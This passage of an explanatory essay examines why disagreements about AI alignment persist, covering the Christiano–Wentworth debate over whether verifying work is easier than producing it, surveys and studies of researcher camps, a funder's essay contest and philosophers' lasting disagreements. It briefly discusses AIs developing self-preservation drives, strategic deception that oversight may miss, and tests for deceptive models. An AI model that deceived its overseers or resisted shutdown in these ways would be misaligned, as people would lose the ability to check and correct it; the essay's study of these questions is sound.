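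| Comparison | One hose | Two hoses | Advantage of two hoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below outdoor temperature, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Below outdoor temperature, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| The same, minus the 13.1°F difference with the machine off | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Below the room's own temperature with the machine off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

The first two rows use the measure Wentworth had chosen in advance, and they contradict both men's predictions. But the room stayed 13°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, probably because the rooms next to it were cooler, so this measure mostly missed the effect of the hose. Wentworth therefore switched to the comparison in the last row, which supports his original guess. He had a good reason, but he switched only after seeing the data, and he told readers to be suspicious of the change because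 of that. The third row uses another correction, which looks about as defensible and gives a smaller advantage.

The two came closer to agreeing on the calculation. Christiano had assumed that the exhaust was hotter than it is, which made his estimate of the loss too low by about half. He had also overlooked that part of the suction reduces the air leaking out of the house instead of drawing more air in. These two errors roughly cancelled out. A further correction for humidity raised the estimated loss to about 40%. Wentworth endorsed this summary. A 40% loss means a second hose would improve cooling by about 67%, which is between their two predictions.

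They agreed about the machine but still disagreed about its buyers. Christiano guessed that customers overestimate the machine's value by only about 10% on average, because they judge it by how cool the room feels and care less about the rest of the house. Wentworth thought a second hose would add at most $20 to a price of $300–500, so customers who understood the problem would obviously pay for it. Other commenters replied that a second hose might need a larger box and cost more to ship, and that the machine cooled the room well enough with one. To learn what informed customers would choose, someone would have to give them the figures and both prices and see which machine they bought, because temperature measurements alone can't answer that question.

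Christiano thought his own mistake gave his side some support. He had overlooked the point about air leaking out, but he thought someone with very little expertise could appreciate it once another commenter had raised it. He linked this to his view that verification is easier than generation. The episode does show the value of critics, but several intelligent people still needed days of argument to get close to the right answer about a household appliance, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

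### Wentworth's search for a single assumption

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) tries to trace most of his disagreements with Christiano to one assumption. He compares two people's beliefs to two copies of a computer program that differ in one setting. That small difference, which he calls a delta, can make many of their outputs differ.

Wentworth's best guess was that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. When Wentworth adopted this assumption, he arrived at most of Christiano's other views. If verification is easy, delegating alignment work to AI makes sense, and large organisations should work fairly well. AI progress should also be smoother, because users would already have noticed bad algorithms, leaving few easy improvements for AIs to find suddenly. But Wentworth thought that if he investigated a random object in his house, he would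 usually find a flaw he would have paid to avoid. He thought Christiano was almost certainly wrong that verification is generally easy, though he saw a significant chance that people would successfully hand most alignment work to AI anyway.

Christiano didn't reply. One commenter said he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety because he worked for the US government. The forum's curator asked for a response from someone who disagreed with Wentworth, such as someone at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. A commenter named Mark answered that the description was not accurate at all, but that he didn't think he could explain the disagreement well enough for it to be productive. Mark said he preferred to answer questions about his own views, so his answer can't be taken as Christiano's. He added that Christiano thinks hiring is difficult precisely because it is hard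 to verify whether someone is good at their job.

A commenter called Rohin, who shares much of Christiano's outlook, expanded on the objection, saying that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is *easy*, when the actual claim is that it is *easier* than generation. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator would count against the actual claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws.

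Rohin also denied that delegation depends much on either claim. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align AIs four times as smart as themselves. If they failed to align the first AIs, more research by humans alone probably won't save them. If they succeeded, they would be better off using those AIs for the research. Rohin acknowledges that this argument assumes nobody can influence the pace of AI progress. If people can, they have the third option of slowing it down, and the value of that option depends a great deal on whether they can tell if the first AIs are aligned.

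Wentworth rejects the comparison with mathematics that makes checking alignment work seem easier than doing it. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. Wentworth argues that this covers only problems whose solutions are already easy to check. If a hundred people each build one part of an expensive product and it fails on its only launch, the person who made one connector may never learn whether that connector worked. Another commenter replied that complexity theory barely applies to such cases, because nobody has turned them into formal problems. A faster computer wouldn't help, because people don't know what to compute.

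One commenter hoped that much of alignment would turn out to be mathematics, and said they would be comfortable overseeing a team of AIs working on the Riemann hypothesis. That confidence is reasonable for mathematics, where people can check a proof line by line, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers can state their problem as precisely as Riemann stated his.

### Whether naming the assumption helped

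Mark accused Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify while relying on the claim that all the important ones are. Wentworth replied that a single property that people can't check is enough to block delegation if they must get it right to survive. His examples included strategic deception and whether an AI's idea of a "human" matches ours in new situations.

Another commenter then considered a plan to test AIs for many kinds of deception and discard those that show any. The commenter guessed that Mark would give the plan more than a 30% chance of working and Wentworth less than 5%. Mark was more pessimistic than the commenter had guessed. He thought the chance of catching everything dangerous was pretty low, but that developers could also learn how often their training produces deceptive AIs, and stop until they understood more. The commenter concluded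 that the two disagreed about whether companies or governments would stop, and hardly at all about verification.

A dispute should develop this way if hidden assumptions are keeping it unresolved. But this exchange was between two commenters, and there is no sign that Christiano and Wentworth made the same progress. The crux they accepted in 2022 was whether a judge's skill makes any difference until it is almost perfect, while Wentworth's 2024 version was about whether verification is generally easy. A commenter who compared the two found a large disconnect. Others thought the claim was too vague to be useful, and the curator conceded that featuring the post might have been a mistake.

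The record gives fairly good evidence that the parties rely on unstated assumptions. They had used "easier" for years without agreeing on whether it includes the effort of learning what to look for, or whether one undetected flaw is enough for failure. The record gives equally good evidence that even a thoughtful opponent can name the wrong assumption. Both sides have to recognise a crux, and Rohin said that neither he nor Christiano thought the air conditioner had much bearing on alignment. However, one reader of the original post wrote that learning how the air conditioner works had changed their views on AI.

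Underdetermination probably also explains part of the dispute. Wentworth agreed that his claim about hidden flaws was very testable, but said that testing it would take a lot of work, because someone would have to investigate many products in depth. A commenter suggested making the claim precise by asking how much effort it takes to find a significant flaw in a product. People could improve almost anything with enough effort, so a test can decide between the two sides only if they disagree about how much effort finding such a flaw takes.

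Some participants found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers, and one suggested that this disagreement was itself strong evidence against easy verification. It shows that this very general question is hard to settle, but a reader can still check narrower points, such as whether "easy" and "easier" mean the same thing. More usefully, another commenter argued that Christiano and Wentworth have both watched alignment researchers argue for years, so they probably have similar views about how badly those arguments go. They may really disagree about what changes when the debaters are superhuman AIs, and examples about household goods provide little evidence on that question.

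More recent statements have moved somewhat towards testable questions. In 2025, Carlsmith no longer treats alignment research as a single thing to check, and is most optimistic about automating the types that are easiest to evaluate. Yudkowsky's essay-contest comment from the same year is also narrower, since it concerns only AIs trained on bad judges' verdicts.

Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers "can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Wentworth already answers this in the air conditioner post, where he argues that working in steps helps only with problems that somebody notices. Developers could test how well they notice problems by planting faults in AI systems and recording which ones their ordinary checks reveal, and how soon. If the checks missed most of the serious faults, repeating them on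 each new model would provide little reassurance.

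## How AI researchers sort into camps

Christiano and Wentworth have read each other's arguments for years, but most AI researchers haven't followed those arguments. Many don't know the terms alignment researchers use. If people also choose their field and their friends partly by what they already believe, AI researchers can split into camps before most of them have weighed the other side's case.

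### Two camps in a survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The survey went by email to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and roughly one in ten answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported the study.

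Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The table shows the average ratings for seven of the statements.

| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
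| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that beats the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

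Field finds two clusters of opinion. People in the "controllable tool" camp tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that someone can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. People in the "uncontrollable agent" camp expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. But the camps overlap. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

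Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, but by less than 0.4 on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, one of the main premises of the case for concern. They differ much more on whether existing methods can produce such AIs than on self-preservation. These comparisons are rough. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

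Many respondents had little familiarity with basic AI safety terms. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) But not knowing a term is a weak sign of ignorance. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, whether or not they knew the name for the idea.

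Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The survey can't establish this because, although learning the concepts may make people worried, worried people also have more reason to learn them. A fellowship in AI safety, for example, selects worried people and then teaches them the vocabulary. The seven safety researchers could also produce much of the correlation on their own. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale,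 and scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, that difference alone would give a correlation of about −0.18.

One part of the survey was an experiment that could have shown whether reading a warning changes opinions. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, then asked about the statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field reads this as a sign of robust worldviews. It is at least as likely that the test was too small, since only 87 people reached the last part, or about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size would miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations more than half the time, and few people change their worldview after five minutes of reading.

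### What the camps disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They used language models to break guests' arguments about AI in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series, into premises, which could be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or moral judgements. The models also added unstated premises that an argument needed to reach its conclusion. The study then compared every optimistic argument about human extinction with every pessimistic one and looked for the earliest point where the two conflict.

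The first version of the study paired each of 26 optimistic arguments with each of 43 pessimistic ones. Of the 1,118 pairs, 1,072 disagreed. The earliest conflict in a pair was about a causal claim, a forecast or a definition more often than expected from the mix of premises. Truong and colleagues found no significant disagreement about moral values. The main question was whether designers can determine how an advanced AI behaves, or whether its behaviour emerges in ways they can't anticipate.

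Hidden assumptions could be cruxes in these debates, since 96% of the arguments across all AI topics relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, but these were mostly claims like "humanity being destroyed is bad", which nobody in the debate denies. The causal premises are better candidates for cruxes, and speakers left about half of them unstated. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements, but he didn't state his assumption that AI safety can develop the same way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that it can't, because nobody gets a second chance after an extinction.

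Extracting the disagreements required the language models to judge arguments, and their results depended on the instructions. The first version asked for a single root, and for the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy it identified whether people can control AI at all, which is hardly more specific than the dispute itself. A revised version allows several roots and finds three that researchers could study: whether AI will improve gradually, whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of new technology followed by countermeasures applies when one failure is fatal. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme also doesn't separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about evidence. For instance, the investor Marc Andreessen objected on the podcast that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions.

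If the camps differed mainly in their values, more evidence wouldn't bring them together, whereas evidence can in principle reduce disagreements about cause and effect. But people can also pick up beliefs about cause and effect from their colleagues, so we can't tell how anyone came to join a camp just by knowing what the camps disagree about.

### How a field comes to agree with itself

Camps can form simply because people who find an argument convincing are more likely to work on it. Suppose an argument for AI risk persuades 10% of a population, and the persuaded are 20 times as likely as everyone else to join the field. Then

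odds of being persuaded, in the field = odds in the population × 20 = (1/9) × 20 ≈ 2.2,

so about 69% of the field is persuaded. The quality of the argument appears nowhere in this calculation except through the share of the population it persuades, and that makes surprisingly little difference. An argument that persuades only 5% of the population still has a narrow majority in the field (51%), and one that persuades 20% has 83%.

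Selection can also work in the other direction. If persuaded people are 20 times *less* likely to take jobs building more powerful AI, under 1% of the people in those jobs will be persuaded. The two workforces would then disagree almost completely, although they came from the same population and heard the same argument. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, but selection would produce the gap between safety researchers and everyone else in Field's table. The same gap would appear if people became worried by studying the subject. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to survey people before they join and again a few years later.

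People who already find a field's central argument convincing are more likely to join the field, so majority agreement inside it is weak evidence about the argument. The field can still be right. People who think vaccines work are much more likely to become vaccinologists, and vaccines do work. The doubts of outsiders who have never studied the argument are weak evidence too. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen, capable people to study it. A 2023 project came close to this test by having sceptics spend a median of 80 hours on AI risk, but the organisers had picked them because they were sceptical.

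### Distrust among honest researchers

Camps can also last because people discount evidence from those who disagree with them. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models this in a community where everyone is honest and sees all the data. Its example is Lyme disease. Doctors who all want to help their patients have split over whether the infection persists after treatment, and each side dismisses the other's studies.

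1. A group of scientists must choose between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Treatment B is either slightly better or slightly worse. In fact it is better.
2. Each scientist starts with a random belief between 0 and 1, the probability that B is better. Those above 0.5 try B on some patients and tell everyone the results. Those below 0.5 use A, which teaches them nothing new.
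3. Everyone updates, but they trust a result less if the person reporting it holds a very different belief from their own.
4. The group repeats this until its members agree, or until the people who still doubt B no longer listen to those who test it.

If *d* is the distance between two people's beliefs and *m* is how quickly trust falls with distance, their updating rule simplifies to

new belief = (1 − *md*) × belief with full trust + *md* × old belief.

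Once *md* reaches 1, the listener ignores the other person completely. The table follows a supporter who treats ten patients with B and sees seven recover, when B's true success rate is 60%. The supporter and the first sceptic come from O'Connor and Weatherall's example, whose figures match *m* = 2. The second sceptic starts a little lower.

| | Supporter | Sceptic at 0.3 | Sceptic at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
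| Belief before the test | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Weight given to the result | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Belief with full trust | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Actual belief after the test | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Weight given to the supporter's next result | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |

All three move in the right direction, but the supporter moves so far that both sceptics now trust the supporter less. The second sceptic now ignores the supporter's results, and will keep doing so unless the supporter starts to doubt B. If both sceptics had fully trusted the supporter, a single test would have led them to try B themselves.

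Without distrust, every simulated group reached a consensus, usually the correct one. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried with distrust, 50% of the groups ended up divided, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings, and a group counts as divided even if it has only one dissenter. The general pattern is more reliable. The faster trust falls with distance between beliefs, the more people end up with false beliefs. If trust falls slowly enough that nobody is ever ignored, the group still agrees eventually, but takes two or three times as long.

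They claim only that this way of updating is a reasonable shortcut, not that it is fully rational. Someone who is wrong about one thing is more likely to be careless about others, and the obvious way to judge whether someone is wrong is to compare their beliefs with your own. In the 2023 forecasting study, most sceptics likewise wouldn't have changed their forecasts if prominent alignment researchers had become less worried.

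The agents in the model receive reports of experiments and have to decide whether to believe them without examining any arguments, as people do when they judge a piece of work by its source. Someone reading an alignment argument can also check the reasoning, and the more of it they check, the less their distrust of the source matters. Distrust matters most when readers are too busy to check the reasoning, and for claims about experiments they can't repeat.

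*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2020) extends the model to several questions at once. Distrust then produces factions whose members agree on all the questions, even though the questions are unrelated. Field's clusters look a little like these factions, but most of the opinions in them are logically connected. For example, anyone who thinks AIs will have no goals should also think they will be easy to switch off. The opinion that some AIs may have a welfare we should care about had the weakest logical connection to the others, and it barely correlated with them. If trust alone had formed the camps, that opinion would probably have followed camp lines too.

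### Incentives on every side

Safety researchers and employees of AI companies have money and status at stake in this dispute, so it helps to ask what people without such a stake believe.

Some evidence suggests that employers influence researchers' views. In the first version of the podcast study, the odds that a technology executive's conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were about a third lower than an academic's, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the revision, people from industry were also less pessimistic. The study uses public statements and assumes only that speakers are trying to be coherent, so executives may privately worry more than they say. But in Field's survey, the academics' views were much closer to those of industry respondents than to those of safety researchers, though most of the academics presumably don't depend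 on an AI company for their salary. Company salaries therefore can't explain most of the gap between industry respondents and safety researchers.

Funders are harder to assess. Yudkowsky (2025) argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and its circle overestimated how long AI would take and underestimated its danger, because they did not see how hard it is to form beliefs "that aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends". He recalls staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the views represented by two reports, one with a median of about 2050 for transformative AI and another that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. This gives grant-seekers a reason to agree with those views. As MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky also has a stake in the matter.

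Yudkowsky asked people to contradict him, and several did. The philosopher Toby Ord cited a 2017 exercise in which eight staff members of an Oxford institute close to Open Philanthropy privately drew their forecasts for human-level AI. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. People close to the funder could evidently hold other views, but Yudkowsky had asked whether such views ever guided much of its funding. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought most of the funder's AI safety grants had targeted scenarios with earlier or more dangerous AI than the two reports described.

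Another commenter there tested the charge against the superforecasters. The funder's 2020 report had predicted that training a single AI model would cost up to $1 billion by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive training runs of 2024 to cost $35 million. If they had been trying to please the funder, they should have given a much higher figure. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the funder may have signalled that it welcomed estimates lower than its own. That is possible, but if both agreeing and disagreeing with a funder count as flattery, it's hard to say what evidence would count against the charge.

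People can gain reputation by being bold as well as by conforming. Yudkowsky said the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. A co-author replied that the team had asked his advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. People may also want their work to matter, which would give safety researchers a motive to believe in the danger and engineers a motive to believe that powerful AI is near. Neither Field nor Truong and colleagues measured this incentive, which has the least evidence of all those described here.

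### A panel that invited challenges

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which prompted Yudkowsky's thought experiment about essay judges, shows how a panel with known opinions handled arguments against those opinions. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for essays on how likely human-level AI was by 2043, or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it came by 2070. The judges were anonymous Open Philanthropy employees, some from its global health team and some from its long-term future team. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on whether it clarified the concepts.

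All six winners gave reasons to expect AI later or to fear it less. One of the two first-prize essays argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. Another winner estimated the risk from the record of comparable past events. The funder also gave $75,000 to the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, for what Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI.

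When asked how far the essays had changed the funder's mind, Schukraft said they had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the contest had looked for the best challenges to the funder's views, so sceptical winners were no surprise. This only partly explains why sceptical essays won, because an essay arguing that the danger was much greater than the judges thought would also have been a challenge, and the judges who put the risk at 5% had plenty of room to move up.

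A LessWrong comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, called this result predictable. It may have been, but six winners on one side don't prove that the judges were biased. If the judges ignored which side an entry took, the chance of six reassuring winners would have been about 2% if half of the good entries were reassuring, and about 53% if 90% were. Schukraft doesn't report how many of the 135 entries took each side.

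Readers also criticised the winning essays themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay about financial markets and regretted not entering it in the contest. Another reader found it unbelievably obvious that markets weren't expecting human-level AI, while Matthew Barnett thought it valuable to test even obvious claims. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* combined many people's estimates for each stage of a catastrophe. The day after the announcement, Jaime Sevilla wrote that the essay's core problem was treating the estimates for different stages as independent. Suppose one person gives each of two stages a 90% chance and another gives each 10%. Multiplying each person's own estimates gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the estimates for each stage first and then multiplying gives 25%. A reader can check this step without having an opinion about AI. The judges may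 have noticed the problem and liked the essay anyway, since they said they didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

The philosopher David Thorstad had objected to the panel before anyone submitted an essay. He said that effective altruists hold strong and unusual views about AI, and that a foundation awarding a research prize would normally put at most one or two of its own people on the panel. Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink, but answered that the essays were supposed to change the funder's thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. Others agreed that only the funder could say what it found informative. Thorstad replied that the arguments the funder finds compelling may differ from those that actually are.

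### Choosing and rewarding judges

We can learn little from the contest about whether its judges could tell good arguments from bad ones. The funder chose them because they could represent its views, and asked them what had changed their minds. Nobody gave them essays with known errors or rewarded them for correct verdicts. If they chose badly, it may be because they lacked the ability or because they had no particular reason to use it.

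An experimenter could test whether poor incentives hide some of people's ability to judge arguments by giving them arguments with planted errors, paying them for each error they find and fining them for false alarms. If they find many more errors than the same people do in ordinary reading, incentives were part of the problem. Rewards alone may not be enough, since the 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy and its participants still didn't converge. However, the organisers couldn't score answers about 2100 in time to pay anyone for them.

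Who sits on a panel can matter even if all the candidates judge equally well. A panel of five drawn at random from the imaginary field in which 69% are persuaded has a persuaded majority about 82% of the time. A panel of five drawn from the population that the field came from has a persuaded majority less than 1% of the time. Adding judges from the same field wouldn't correct this, but judges from both camps might at least catch different mistakes. An AI company that asks its own staff to check AI-written safety arguments picks a panel much as Open Philanthropy did, and those checkers have an extra reason to be lenient, because a strict verdict could delay the product their salaries depend on.

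## What philosophy's lasting disagreements show

Philosophers spend years learning to analyze arguments, and they rarely have a product whose release depends on their conclusions. They still disagree about free will, the mind and the basis of morality. Carlsmith uses this lasting disagreement to estimate how well people could check the part of alignment research that most resembles philosophy.

### Three ways to judge research

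Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a precise measurement improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. Some alignment work is of this kind, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes physics, biology and mathematics, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but further experiments or formal proof limit the answers they can give. In conceptual research, people can't get experimental results or formal proofs in time to limit their answers this way. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

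The categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. His examples of conceptual research include early proposals for AI debate and much of the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Topics can also change category. As AI has improved, researchers have been able to test ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical.

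Carlsmith thinks people judge work in normal science fairly well, because experts there often reach consensus. In conceptual fields he sees widespread disagreement that is hard to resolve, so he concludes that human judgement there is risky to rely on, though not worthless. This applies the same inference from disagreement to whole fields. His conclusion also has some support that doesn't depend on disagreement, since people learn to judge well partly by finding out when they were wrong, which philosophers seldom do.

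### What philosophers disagree about

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the second of two large surveys of professional philosophers. The 2009 survey had 30 questions and 931 respondents from 99 departments. The 2020 survey had 100 questions and 1,785 respondents. The table counts people who accept a view together with those who lean towards it. Most of the rest were undecided or rejected the choice.

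| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 | Main rival | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a god? | Atheism | 73% | 67% | Theism | 15% | 19% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if earlier events determine what we do (compatibilism) | 59% | 59% | Yes, because they don't (libertarianism) | 14% | 19% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes | 56% | 62% | No | 28% | 26% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 57% | 52% | No | 27% | 32% |

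Support for the leading answer fell on two of these questions, rose on one and stayed level on the other. Even these small shifts may not mean that philosophers changed their minds, because the 2020 survey covered a wider range of philosophers.

Since the answers exclude one another, the share of philosophers who are right can't be larger than the biggest camp. On free will that is 59%, and if compatibilism is false it is at most 19%. (The minimum error rate for the two conference committees came from similar reasoning, and it also assumed that there is a right answer.)

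Chalmers, who co-wrote the surveys, argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 open problems. Chalmers counts about ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. By contrast, philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

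Philosophers do agree about many smaller claims. Nearly all accept Edmund Gettier's argument that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, because a justified belief can be true merely by luck. Chalmers asked philosophers online for other arguments that almost everyone accepts. The great majority of the suggestions refuted a specific theory, and very few established an answer to a big question.

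### Valid arguments and deniable premises

Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always have a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so opponents can agree that it is valid and still reject its conclusion by denying a premise.

A well-known argument about consciousness involves "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but with no experiences.

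1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of them, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, consciousness is not purely physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is not purely physical.

The 2009 survey included a question about the first two steps. Of the respondents, 16% rejected step 1 by saying zombies are inconceivable, 36% rejected step 2 by saying they are conceivable but not possible, and 23% accepted both steps. The argument's opponents therefore disagree about what is wrong with it, though none of them has to find a mistake in its logic.

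Validity still limits what people can believe. If an argument is valid, then

doubt about the conclusion ≤ sum of the doubts about the premises,

where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. Someone who gives each premise of the zombie argument 95% must give the conclusion at least 85%. Someone who gives the second premise only 20% and the others 95% could put the conclusion as low as 10%. The two agree about the logic and about two of the three premises.

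Chalmers admits that philosophers sometimes start by rejecting a conclusion and work backwards to find a premise to deny. This is consistent with the inequality, though it looks like bias. Someone with strong independent reasons to think a conclusion false should doubt at least one premise of any valid argument for it. But a stubborn person would also work backwards, so an observer would have difficulty telling the two apart.

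Premise deniability doesn't explain why philosophers agree on so few premises, so Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations, some of which correspond to explanations of the alignment dispute. Philosophical questions may be too far from any clear data, which is a form of underdetermination. Philosophers may also follow their teachers and protect their careers, which is sorting, though Chalmers notes that scientists do this too. Human minds may be poorly suited to philosophy, perhaps because evolution never favoured skill at it. In many disputes, the parties may be using a word in different senses without noticing, which is similar to the hidden crux assumption. Chalmers thinks this is common in debates about free will, but that a real disagreement often remains after the parties clarify the word.

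His other two explanations are less relevant to alignment. One is that some questions, perhaps including moral ones, may have no objective answer. The other is that when philosophers find a method that settles a question, they tend to hand it to a new science, as happened with physics and psychology, so the questions still called philosophical are mostly the ones nobody can settle. Chalmers objects that this doesn't explain why these particular questions were left over. He thinks all seven explanations are probably partly right but don't fully explain the lack of convergence.

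### Whether an outsider should trust philosophy

Brennan, in *Scepticism about Philosophy* (2010), draws a harsher conclusion. He imagines an outsider with no philosophical opinions who wants to believe the true answers but wants just as much to avoid false ones. He compares philosophers to thousands of people who want to go to São Paulo and board flights out of Dallas at random. A few hundred get there. Unlike the travellers, philosophers can't tell whether they have arrived. His argument runs roughly as follows.

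1. Equally careful philosophers who know the same arguments reach incompatible answers.
2. The outsider has no good reason to expect to do better than they did.
3. So the outsider would probably end up with a false answer.
4. Someone who cares equally about finding truth and avoiding error should adopt a belief only if it is more likely true than false.
5. So the outsider should stay agnostic.

The rule in step 4 is a special case. If a true belief is worth *G*, a false one costs *L* and staying agnostic is worth nothing, then believing is worthwhile only if

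probability of being right > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Brennan's outsider gives equal weight to the harm of a false belief and the value of a true one, so the threshold for accepting a claim is a 50% chance that it is true. If a false belief is 99 times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold rises to 99%. An executive deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system is closer to the second case.

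Brennan illustrates step 3 with ten theories of consciousness, each accepted by a tenth of philosophers. Real opinion is less evenly divided. An outsider who picked up views in proportion to their popularity would have a better than even chance of being right about free will if the most popular view is correct. So Brennan's argument also requires the majority to be a poor guide, which disagreement alone can't show. He recognises that people don't pick up views at random. For example, a student at Harvard is more likely to become a follower of Kant than a student at the Australian National University is. If influences like this cause much of the disagreement, someone free of them might do better than the average philosopher. Brennan leaves this open because it depends on how people form beliefs.

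Brennan considers the reply that equally good thinkers can reasonably disagree, for instance because one values simplicity more and the other cares more about fitting common sense. He accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that the outsider asked for true beliefs and would get only justified ones. Another reply is that philosophers make progress by refuting theories. He answers that too many theories remain, and that some refuted ones come back in better forms.

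People also object that Brennan's argument undermines itself because it is philosophy too. He answers that philosophical methods may work reliably on a small set of issues, and that the sceptic needs them to work on only a few, such as probability and what makes two people equally qualified. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes a lot to anyone who hopes to check arguments, because readers can evaluate Brennan's argument, including its weak third step, without settling any of the big questions.

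A checker can also be useful just by rejecting bad arguments, though that wouldn't satisfy Brennan's outsider. But a checker can do this without evaluating anything, by rejecting every argument. Walker (2022), in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo, the Accuracy of Your Philosophical Beliefs Is Doo-Doo*, argues that where three or more views compete, people would be more accurate if they disbelieved all of them. If one of ten rival theories is true, someone who rejects all ten is right about nine without reading any of them, but a developer who needs the one correct answer would never get it this way.

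### How order and wording change philosophers' judgements

Experimenters can test whether philosophers are unreliable judges without relying on disagreement, by giving them the same problem in different forms. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

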